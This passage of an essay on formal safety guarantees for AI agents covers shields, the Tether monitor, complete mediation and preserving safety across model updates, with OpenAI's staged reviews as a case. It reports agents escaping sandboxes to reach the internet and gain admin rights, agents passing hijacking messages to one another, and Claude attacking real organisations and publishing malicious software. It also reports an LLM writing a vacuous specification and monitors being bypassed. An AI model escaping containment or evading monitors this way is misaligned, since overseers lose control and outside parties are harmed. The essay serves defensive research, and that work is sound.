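where g is the cost of the stretch, V estimates the cost of finishing the task from a given state, s and s′ are the states before and after the stretch, and τ is a tolerance. Suppose V(s) is 100 and τ is 5%. A stretch that costs 30 and leaves an estimated 72 still to pay passes, because 102 is below 105. If it left 80, it would fail. When no stretch passes, a trusted solver chooses the next action.

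The safety proof is short because the system executes only actions the verifier has approved. The proof assumes that the verifier is exact and that the solver always has an approved action to offer. V can be a learned estimate, since a mistake in V wastes money but cannot break a constraint. Zhou and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail if a learned estimate also decides which actions are safe.

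The experiments covered energy control, including batteries and power-plant scheduling, but not software agents. One 12-billion-parameter language model broke the battery constraints in 98% of episodes when it acted directly, but never when it acted through the verifier. An adversary with full knowledge of the verifier could not cause a violation either, and could only force the system to rely entirely on the solver. In the power-plant task, drafts from a smaller language model made the system almost three times as fast as using the solver at every step, but raised costs by 2.1%.

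Tether's disposable layer serves as the verifier for a coding agent, but no trusted solver can finish an arbitrary coding task. So the usual fallback is to do nothing, which keeps the safety guarantee but gives up any guarantee of useful work.

### What the checker has to observe

Zhong and Zhu (2026) work out in *AI Harness* how much information a shield needs to do better than refuse. A *harness* is the software between a model and its tools. It receives the model's proposal and any reports about the system's condition, then accepts, changes, delays or refuses the proposal. Several different states of the system may look the same to the harness.

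Let S(x, a) be the set of interventions that are safe in state x when the model proposes a. Zhong and Zhu prove that a harness without memory can keep the system within a chosen set of states exactly when, for every observation y and proposal a,

the sets S(x, a), for all the states x in the chosen set that fit y and a, have at least one intervention in common.

Suppose an agent tries to update a record held on two servers, only one of which currently has the authoritative copy. If the harness cannot determine which one, sending the update to either server could be a mistake, and only waiting is safe. With enough information about the servers to identify the right one, the harness can send the update there.

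Zhong and Zhu tested this by giving a language model a series of record updates to make and removing one resource at a time from the harness. They ran 450 episodes with each version. The results cover the 428 in which the model's proposals stayed within the range assumed in the analysis.

| Version of the harness | Safety violations | Episodes completed | Completions it could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
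| Full | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| No reports on the servers' condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited authority to choose a server | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| No check on whether updates took effect | 0 | 410 | None |

All four versions were safe, including the one that never finished anything. In the last version, the harness received the same acknowledgement whether or not an update had gone through. Trying again might therefore repeat the update (a payment, for example), and moving on might leave it undone.

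The analysis did not cover the other 22 episodes, about 5%, so this guarantee is narrower than those of Moon and Varshney or Zhou and colleagues, which cover any proposal.

Zhong and Zhu also found that ignoring the agent's history can make a shield much too strict. Suppose the history that brings an agent to state 0 always leads it to propose "left", which is safe there, while "right" would cause a failure. In state 1, it always proposes "right", and only "left" would cause a failure. An analyst who tracks only the state, and allows for every proposal the agent might make under any history, including histories that don't lead to that state, has to plan for both proposals in both states, so no state counts as safe.

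In the example, the harness can only accept proposals. If it could also refuse, and refusing were always safe, dropping the history would make it less useful but not less safe. So I think the result matters most where stopping does damage, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a company's data.

### How Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of realistic software tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews each command. They tested it with its normal rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

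| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, normal rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks. The arithmetic used earlier for testing would bound its failure rate at about 0.9% for independent attacks of the same kind. But the 344 include only attacks in which Tether can trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so the results probably overstate its effectiveness somewhat. And on LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks and raised a third as many false alarms.

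Two-thirds of Tether's false alarms were for edits to protected files that the task had not called for. A user might want to know about those edits anyway. Other false alarms came from commands that open Secret files while searching a whole disk. False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would block about 46 harmless runs for each real attack, and 98% of its alarms would be false.

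The Lean proofs cover the policy but not the translation from system calls to abstract actions. To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues had another language model try to steal or alter files in ten tasks. It succeeded 40% of the time against an early version of Tether, because the tracer missed some file operations. After two rounds of repairs, none of its attempts succeeded. The early attacks did not contradict any theorem, since the policy can only check the actions that the translation produces.

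### Harm made of permitted actions

An agent can add a back door to a program it has permission to edit. It writes to the right file, so only the meaning of the new code is harmful. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs can be judged only by reading the content, and concluded that no formal monitor can handle them. In many other runs, the agent used databases or left programs running in the background. Tether can detect these operations and either block them or ask the user, but it cannot yet follow what happens inside them.

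Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. A language model could read the text and label it for the policy, as Sistla and colleagues suggest, but the guarantee would hold only when the label was right.

Harm can also build up from actions that are each acceptable on their own. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of an agent that transfers $4,800 to the same account five times. Each transfer looks normal, but together they amount to fraud, because someone has split a large payment to stay below a reporting threshold. A checker with no memory of earlier requests approves all five.

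Adding memory solves this case. If the state includes a running total and the policy caps transfers to one account at $10,000 a day, the shield allows two transfers and blocks the third, which would bring the total to $14,400. But someone has to think of the rule, and even then an agent could spread the money over several accounts or days.

Marín and Chaudhary want to catch patterns for which nobody has written a complete rule. Their proposed monitor estimates risk it cannot observe directly from signs such as a change in the agent's usual behaviour. It allows an action only if the evidence in favour of the action exceeds that estimate by a margin. They call this a design principle, not a theorem, and have not yet tested it. The monitor could be a useful addition to a shield, but it provides a different kind of assurance from a proof that the agent cannot exceed a spending limit.

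### Complete mediation and the incidents of 2026

All these guarantees assume complete mediation, meaning that no action can bypass the check. The idea goes back to the *reference monitor*, which James Anderson described in 1972 as a component that checks every access to protected resources, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse thoroughly. Sistla and colleagues built Tether on this model.

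The requirement is demanding because an agent can act through routes other than network connections, such as a program that keeps running after its command ends, a file that another program later opens, or memory that two programs share. Tether blocks some of these routes because its tracer cannot follow them. It can read encrypted web requests only when they go to the simulated websites in its tests, a gap that needs to be closed before wider use.

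OpenAI's July 2026 case, introduced earlier, shows how mediation can fail. The test environment permitted one restricted route out, and the agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software that controlled that route. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that the agents had found a way out by late May. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent posting messages to other agents but did nothing. OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service that provided the route. Two weeks later, agents had administrator rights on one of its research clusters. Monitoring protects a system only if an alarm leads to a refusal or a shutdown.

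After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and, Willison reports, found three incidents involving six runs. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. However, the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests, so Claude could reach real organisations without escaping the test environment. It attacked them as if they were part of the exercise, targeting one because its name matched that of a fictional company in the test. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before its removal about an hour later.

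Here too, the real environment differed from what people had assumed. A simple attempt to reach an outside address from inside the environment would have revealed the mistake before the tests began.

People disagree about how much the models' abilities contributed to such failures. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped as OpenAI's agents did, and that people are surprised only because they expected OpenAI's isolation to be better. A post by the security company Trail of Bits, quoted in Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), puts more weight on the models. It concludes that an ordinary virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Virtual machines have too many features that an agent can attack, and even a display adds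 to them. Both views suggest testing the actual barrier against the strongest available model instead of assuming that it is secure because of its type.

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by removing a route to harm instead of guarding it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The potential damage grows with access, and Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Keeping passwords and other credentials out of the agent's environment limits the damage, because the agent cannot leak them. Willison describes a product that gives the agent's code a placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real key only in requests to an approved site.

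Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a problem that stronger sandboxes would not solve. Agents in separate sandboxes found that they could leave instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the message on as "the two halves of a worm". Email, shared documents and messaging apps could carry such messages between personal assistants that belong to different people. Green notes that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will spread these messages, but that nobody has yet seen this happen outside a test.

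Sandboxing each agent separately does not contain a group of agents that can write to the same place. Isolating them completely would, but a personal assistant that cannot read email is of little use. Labels offer partial protection. Tether's policy, for instance, prevents an agent that has read untrusted data from gaining administrator rights or editing most protected files. It would be harder to stop the agent from passing on instructions from that data in an email it has permission to send, because the harm lies in what the email means.

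### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

1. Which event does the guarantee rule out? "The agent is safe" is too vague to prove, but "no file labelled Secret reaches an outside computer" is specific enough.

2. Can the specification actually fail? In a comparison run in which Moon and Varshney let the language model read the framework's code while it wrote the specification, it left one field permanently empty. A rule about that field's contents was then true whatever the agent did, and the proof passed Dafny and three automated quality checks. *ActGov* (2026) describes a method that may catch some weak policies. A language model drafts the rules, and a solver searches for cases that expose a gap or a conflict between them.

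3. Who has checked the parts that the proof takes for granted? For Tether these include the operating system, the tracer, the proxy and the translation into abstract actions.

4. Has anyone tried every route out of the system as it is now deployed, including routes that are supposed to be switched off?

5. Where can this agent leave something that another agent will read?

6. What happens after a refusal, and can the shield block a repair? Willison reports an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who puts its success rate at 80%. In a few runs Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode, which had let the program start, blocked the command to stop it.

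7. Which cases did the testers leave out, and did the people who wrote the policy see the test cases first?

8. Which changes to the model, its tools or its surroundings would mean that someone has to redo the proof?

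## Keeping the guarantee when the AI system changes

AI developers rarely leave a system unchanged for long. They train it further, replace it with a successor or let it rewrite parts of its own software. Each change is also a transition from one version of the system to the next, and a lasting guarantee has to hold through all of them.

### What has to survive a change

A certificate for one version of a system does not by itself cover the next, however small the change. Suppose an update lowers the braking distance of the cart's proved driver from 5 to 4. Both versions give the same commands in the four test runs from the first section, but the new one crashes when the cart starts at 11. The old proof is still correct, but it applies only to the version with a braking distance of 5.

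A shield's guarantee still holds if an update changes only which actions the AI system proposes, but it can fail if the update affects anything else. Developers might give the new version a tool that the shield doesn't check, or the new version might be good enough at hacking to find a way around the shield that the previous version missed. A system that can edit its own software might also edit the shield.

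So it isn't enough that the current version is safe. The invariant for a chain of versions needs two parts:

- The current version, together with any shield around it, is safe.
- Nothing can replace that version, or change the rule for replacing it, without passing a check that both parts will still hold afterwards.

If the first version satisfies both parts, then by induction every later version does too. Without the second part, a safe version could install an unsafe successor, because installing software might not break any of its rules.

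### Omohundro's scaffolding

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) proposed a way to build such a chain. He argued that people need to protect themselves against harmful autonomous systems, but that designing this protection will probably require powerful autonomous systems. Builders of stone arches had a similar problem, because an arch is unstable until it is finished. They built the arch on a wooden form and removed the form at the end.

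In Omohundro's version, people build a sequence of provably safe AI systems. Each one helps build a more powerful, less limited successor and prove that the successor is safe. The early systems also help people model human values and forms of government.

In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) gave examples of rules for the first stages: systems should run only on specified hardware, stay within their allocated resources, and not replicate on their own or improve themselves in uncontrolled ways. Such rules are fairly easy to formalise because they concern computers rather than the wider world. He wanted proof because the risks are so large. He wrote that an AI that had learned human morality by reinforcement learning might be safe, but that it was hard to see how anyone could become convinced enough to deploy it. He left the rules for advanced systems that act in the world to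 later work.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, described mechanisms that could enforce the chain. They would build proof-carrying code into computer hardware, which would not run any program without a valid proof. The proof checker can be very small. The one for MetaMath, a formal proof language, is 300 lines of Python. They also proposed "meta-contracts", rules about changing other rules. One might require a vote before anyone alters a safety specification. Such a meta-contract could enforce the second part of the invariant.

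### What each stage hands to the next

For the chain to hold, each stage has to hand over

- a specification that covers the successor's new abilities,
- a world model that stays accurate when the successor uses them,
- a proof, within that model, that the successor meets the specification, and
- the checker and the replacement rule, either unchanged or changed only as the old rule permits.

The proof is the most reliable of these, since the checker rejects a mistake no matter who makes it. The specification is probably the weakest. A limit on memory use may be enough for a system that only proves theorems, but not for a successor that talks to people. If each stage passed on the old rules unchanged, the last system could manipulate its users even if every proof in the chain were valid.

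Someone therefore has to write new rules, and the more the current AI helps, the more easily its mistakes can pass into every later stage. A checker cannot catch these mistakes, because it only compares a system with the specification it is given. The previous section described a language model that wrote a rule no agent could break, and the proof checker accepted the result.

A world model can also be accurate enough for one version of an AI system but not for the next, even if the world stays the same. OpenAI's model of its package registry, for instance, was good enough until agents could find and exploit the registry's flaws.

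When a system replaces its checker, it can prove that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would also accept. But it cannot prove that its own axioms, or any stronger ones, are consistent. People have to decide whether to trust the axioms at the start, and again whenever someone strengthens them. In practice they rarely need to be strengthened, because the axioms of ordinary mathematics are already strong enough for most proofs about software.

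### No general test for the next change

Perhaps an algorithm could predict, before each change, whether safety will survive it. Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 paper models self-modification as a fixed procedure Φ that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). If P is the set of safe behaviours, then Φ preserves the safety status of x when

the behaviour of x is in P exactly when the behaviour of Φ(x) is in P.

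Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide this for every x. The theorem's most important technical condition is that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem, which concerns the function a program computes, to the modification Φ rather than to the AI system itself. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the effect of Φ depends only on the function it computes, so whether Φ preserves the safety status is a property of that function. Some functions have this property and others lack it, so Rice's theorem applies.

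He concludes that even when we know a system is safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next change will keep it safe. The theorem doesn't imply this conclusion, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the change deletes every answer except one. This change makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "no" is right for every program known to be safe.

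For bans on bad events, though, the conclusion is true, even when the old version is provably safe and the update changes a single number. We can prove this with the cart. For any program M, we can build a driver that keeps the cart still while it simulates M. If M halts, the driver then drives as usual and brakes at distance 5. This driver is provably safe whether or not M halts. After an update that changes 5 to 4, the new driver crashes from a start at 11 if M halts, but never moves the cart if M runs forever. Predicting whether the update is safe would therefore decide whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every M.

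Certification can last while a system keeps changing if the developers limit the changes. Suppose an updater may set the cart's braking distance to any whole number from 5 upwards. The driver can then keep changing forever, and one proof covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita is therefore too strong in inferring that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he no longer counts as general. He also says that his theorem need not apply to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system gives up some of its ability to improve.

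He also argues against using one AI to supervise another, which bears on scaffolding, where each stage helps vet the next. A supervisor that can fully audit a general AI must also be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on. The argument works against a supervisor that has to rely on its own insight to judge whatever the AI becomes, but a proof checker doesn't need that insight. The same 300 lines can check a proof from a system far more capable than any person, so the regress can stop with the checker.

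### Admitting only changes that carry a proof

A rule outside the system can avoid the general question by accepting a new version only if it comes with a valid proof that it satisfies the invariant. Otherwise the old version stays in place.

The rule also rejects some safe changes. For example, if M never halts but nobody can prove it, lowering the braking distance in the driver that simulates M is harmless, but the rule still rejects the update. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a real drawback because the system loses every improvement whose proof is too long or too hard to find. He also objects that re-checking after each change has no general guarantee of being correct. But the rule doesn't have to judge every change correctly, because it may reject safe ones. It only has to reject every change that is unsafe within the world model.

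Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems deployed under their scheme will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as conventional programs with proofs. Until that is possible, a rule requiring proofs about a language model's own behaviour would block nearly every training update.

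The rule is more practical for the software around the model. Engineers could prove that an update replaces the network's parameters and leaves the shield's code, the permissions and the list of tools unchanged. This is ordinary software verification, and the shield's guarantee then carries over to the new version, but only to the extent that complete mediation still holds. If the evidence for complete mediation is that the previous model failed to escape, engineers have to repeat the test with the new model.

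### Acting before the check is finished

If a new version starts work before the check ends, it acts without a certificate for at least as long as the check takes. Gumbau Mezquita calls this period the uncertified window.

Suppose a system updates once a day and each check takes six hours. If the system runs each new version without waiting for the check, it is uncertified a quarter of the time, and at 10,000 actions an hour it takes 60,000 actions before each check finishes. If the check takes 30 hours, each update arrives before the check on the previous one is done, so the system never runs a version that has passed.

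The remedy is to wait until the new version has been checked before using it. In Gumbau Mezquita's account, the system halts during the check, which makes it unavailable. Developers can often avoid this by running the old, certified version in the meantime, which only delays the improvement. That is harder with a system that learns from every observation, because each observation creates another version to check. It is also a poor choice when the update fixes a dangerous flaw in the old version.

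Developers could shorten the check by testing each new version instead of proving anything about it. Gumbau Mezquita describes a scheme of this kind, in which developers certify a system at 99.9% confidence, allow one change, then certify it again. He considers this close to current industry practice. To show how it can fail, he constructs a sequence of versions and adds one test for each new version, so version 10 is given tests 0 to 10 and version 11 is given tests 0 to 11. Each version behaves well on exactly the inputs in its tests and badly on all others, so it gets a perfect score even though it is unsafe.

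He doesn't suggest that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident. But something similar could happen if developers train each version on the failures that their tests reveal, because the training may remove those failures without removing their cause.

### The argument from perpetual control

*Designing for perpetual control* argues that the main difficulty is how long the constraints have to last. The essay opens with a 2024 remark by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compared the search for AI that stays just as safe with every new iteration to the search for a perpetual motion machine.

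The essay's argument concerns a machine that keeps learning and can keep itself running without people. Learning changes the machine, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of the paths those changes could take are safe for humanity. Given enough time, the machine seems bound to stray onto an unsafe path, and it would only have to reach a fatal state once. Its builders can add mechanisms to correct the drift, but according to the essay, these are likely to fail as the machine and the world keep affecting each other. Some changes come from outside the machine, and parts that happen to help it keep running persist, whether or not anyone designed them to. The control code might therefore stay intact while hidden changes elsewhere make the machine dangerous.

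A system can stay safe even when only a low fraction of its possible paths are safe. A driver that picks commands at random will eventually crash an unshielded cart, but with a shield it never crashes, no matter how many of the possible command sequences would otherwise end at the wall. Running for longer adds danger only if some steps risk leaving the safe set.

The analogy with physics also has a weakness. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine because such a machine, by definition, gets no energy from outside. A control mechanism can use outside energy to repair itself and replace damaged copies of its code, and no known law of physics implies that this must fail. The essay asserts that evolutionary dynamics would defeat such corrections but doesn't derive this claim. It says in a footnote that if someone derived such a result and others verified it, researchers should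 shift their effort from controlling highly capable AI to stopping its development.

The essay is more convincing about long periods, because a risk of exactly zero is hard to believe in practice. Hardware wears out, and specifications and world models go out of date. If each new version has a 1% chance of breaking the chain, the chance of a break reaches 63% after 100 versions and approaches certainty if the changes never end.

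A reader replied that sufficiently competent AI systems could reduce the risk faster than it accumulates. This is mathematically possible. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each version, the total never reaches 2%. But each version would have to be twice as reliable as the last while also being more powerful, and nobody has shown how to achieve that.

The same reader asked who is supposed to be in control. The reader argued that people can't expect to control much more intelligent systems for long, but that a community of such systems might control itself. Humanity is also a learning machine that never stops changing, so the argument would apply to us as well. This is a fair challenge to the claim that lasting self-control is impossible. It is less reassuring about human survival, because the essay concerns things that the machine can do without, and a community of AI systems could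 preserve itself for a very long time without preserving us.

### Temporary constraints

A more modest aim is to develop constraints that only have to hold temporarily. They would give researchers more time to study long-term control and let them experiment with powerful and possibly surprising systems under limits. Dalrymple's plan to use AI for a few bounded tasks while people work out the question of values has the same purpose.

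The argument from perpetual control has much less force against such a plan. If each version carries a 1% risk, the total risk over ten versions is under 10%. That is still far too high a risk of catastrophe, but engineers can work on reducing a finite total.

The total risk, though, depends on the number of changes rather than the number of years. If AI speeds up research so much that a new version appears every week, there will be 104 versions in two years, and the same 1% risk per version adds up to about 65%. A temporary constraint should therefore limit how often and how much the system changes, as well as how long it runs.

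If a time limit runs out before anyone has solved the long-term problem, people must still be able to extend it or shut the system down. Omohundro's scaffolding has no fixed end date. Its constraints stay until there is a proof about the final system, just as builders leave the wooden form in place until the arch can stand. This avoids removing the constraints too early, but if the proof never arrives, they have to stay indefinitely, and the problem of perpetual control returns.

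### How OpenAI reviews each transition

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles its most advanced models between training and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model goes through three stages, and that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model advances to the next stage.

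| Stage | Where the model operates | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous uses, and monitoring |
| Public release | A far wider range of users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers, and investigations after the event |

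During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It puts several layers of isolation around the model and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through them. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. For the most advanced models, output also stops if the central system becomes unavailable.

Those 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured internet naming service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. A shield would have had to block the first message. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It now stops a job automatically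 if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Before staff may use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. It checks for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the new model behaves. Once the model passes, its actions can directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to develop and run its software. This is the most delicate transition in a chain of versions, because those systems may include the ones that build and check the successor. The second part of the invariant then depends on access controls inside the company.

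OpenAI requires further evaluations, including automated attacks on the model, before releasing it to the public. It also reviews the alerts raised during staff use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

These reviews make it harder for a dangerous model to advance, but they rely on judgement and on tests that can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that the evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added a monitor that follows the model's full sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.

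The pause was a sensible use of a fallback, and it shows that a model can go back a stage. The replay is weaker evidence because it tested the safeguards on the failures that had prompted them, which reveals little about how they would handle a new kind of failure. Gumbau Mezquita's growing list of tests has the same limitation.

OpenAI's decisions also involve a good deal of discretion, while a proof checker allows none. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks of a highly capable model be "sufficiently minimized" before deployment. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

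The standard also changes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI was right to replace it, but each time people rewrite the standard, they need to show that the new one still rules out the original harm. Otherwise, a series of passed reviews does not prove by induction that the system still avoids that harm.

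Reviews between stages also miss the many changes within a stage, since each training update produces a new version of the system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* partly addresses this gap by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

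On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt common checks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. A company that waits for its checks can lose ground to one that doesn't, and common rules would help with this problem, which no proof can solve. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it, and no one could begin to prove a formal guarantee without both.
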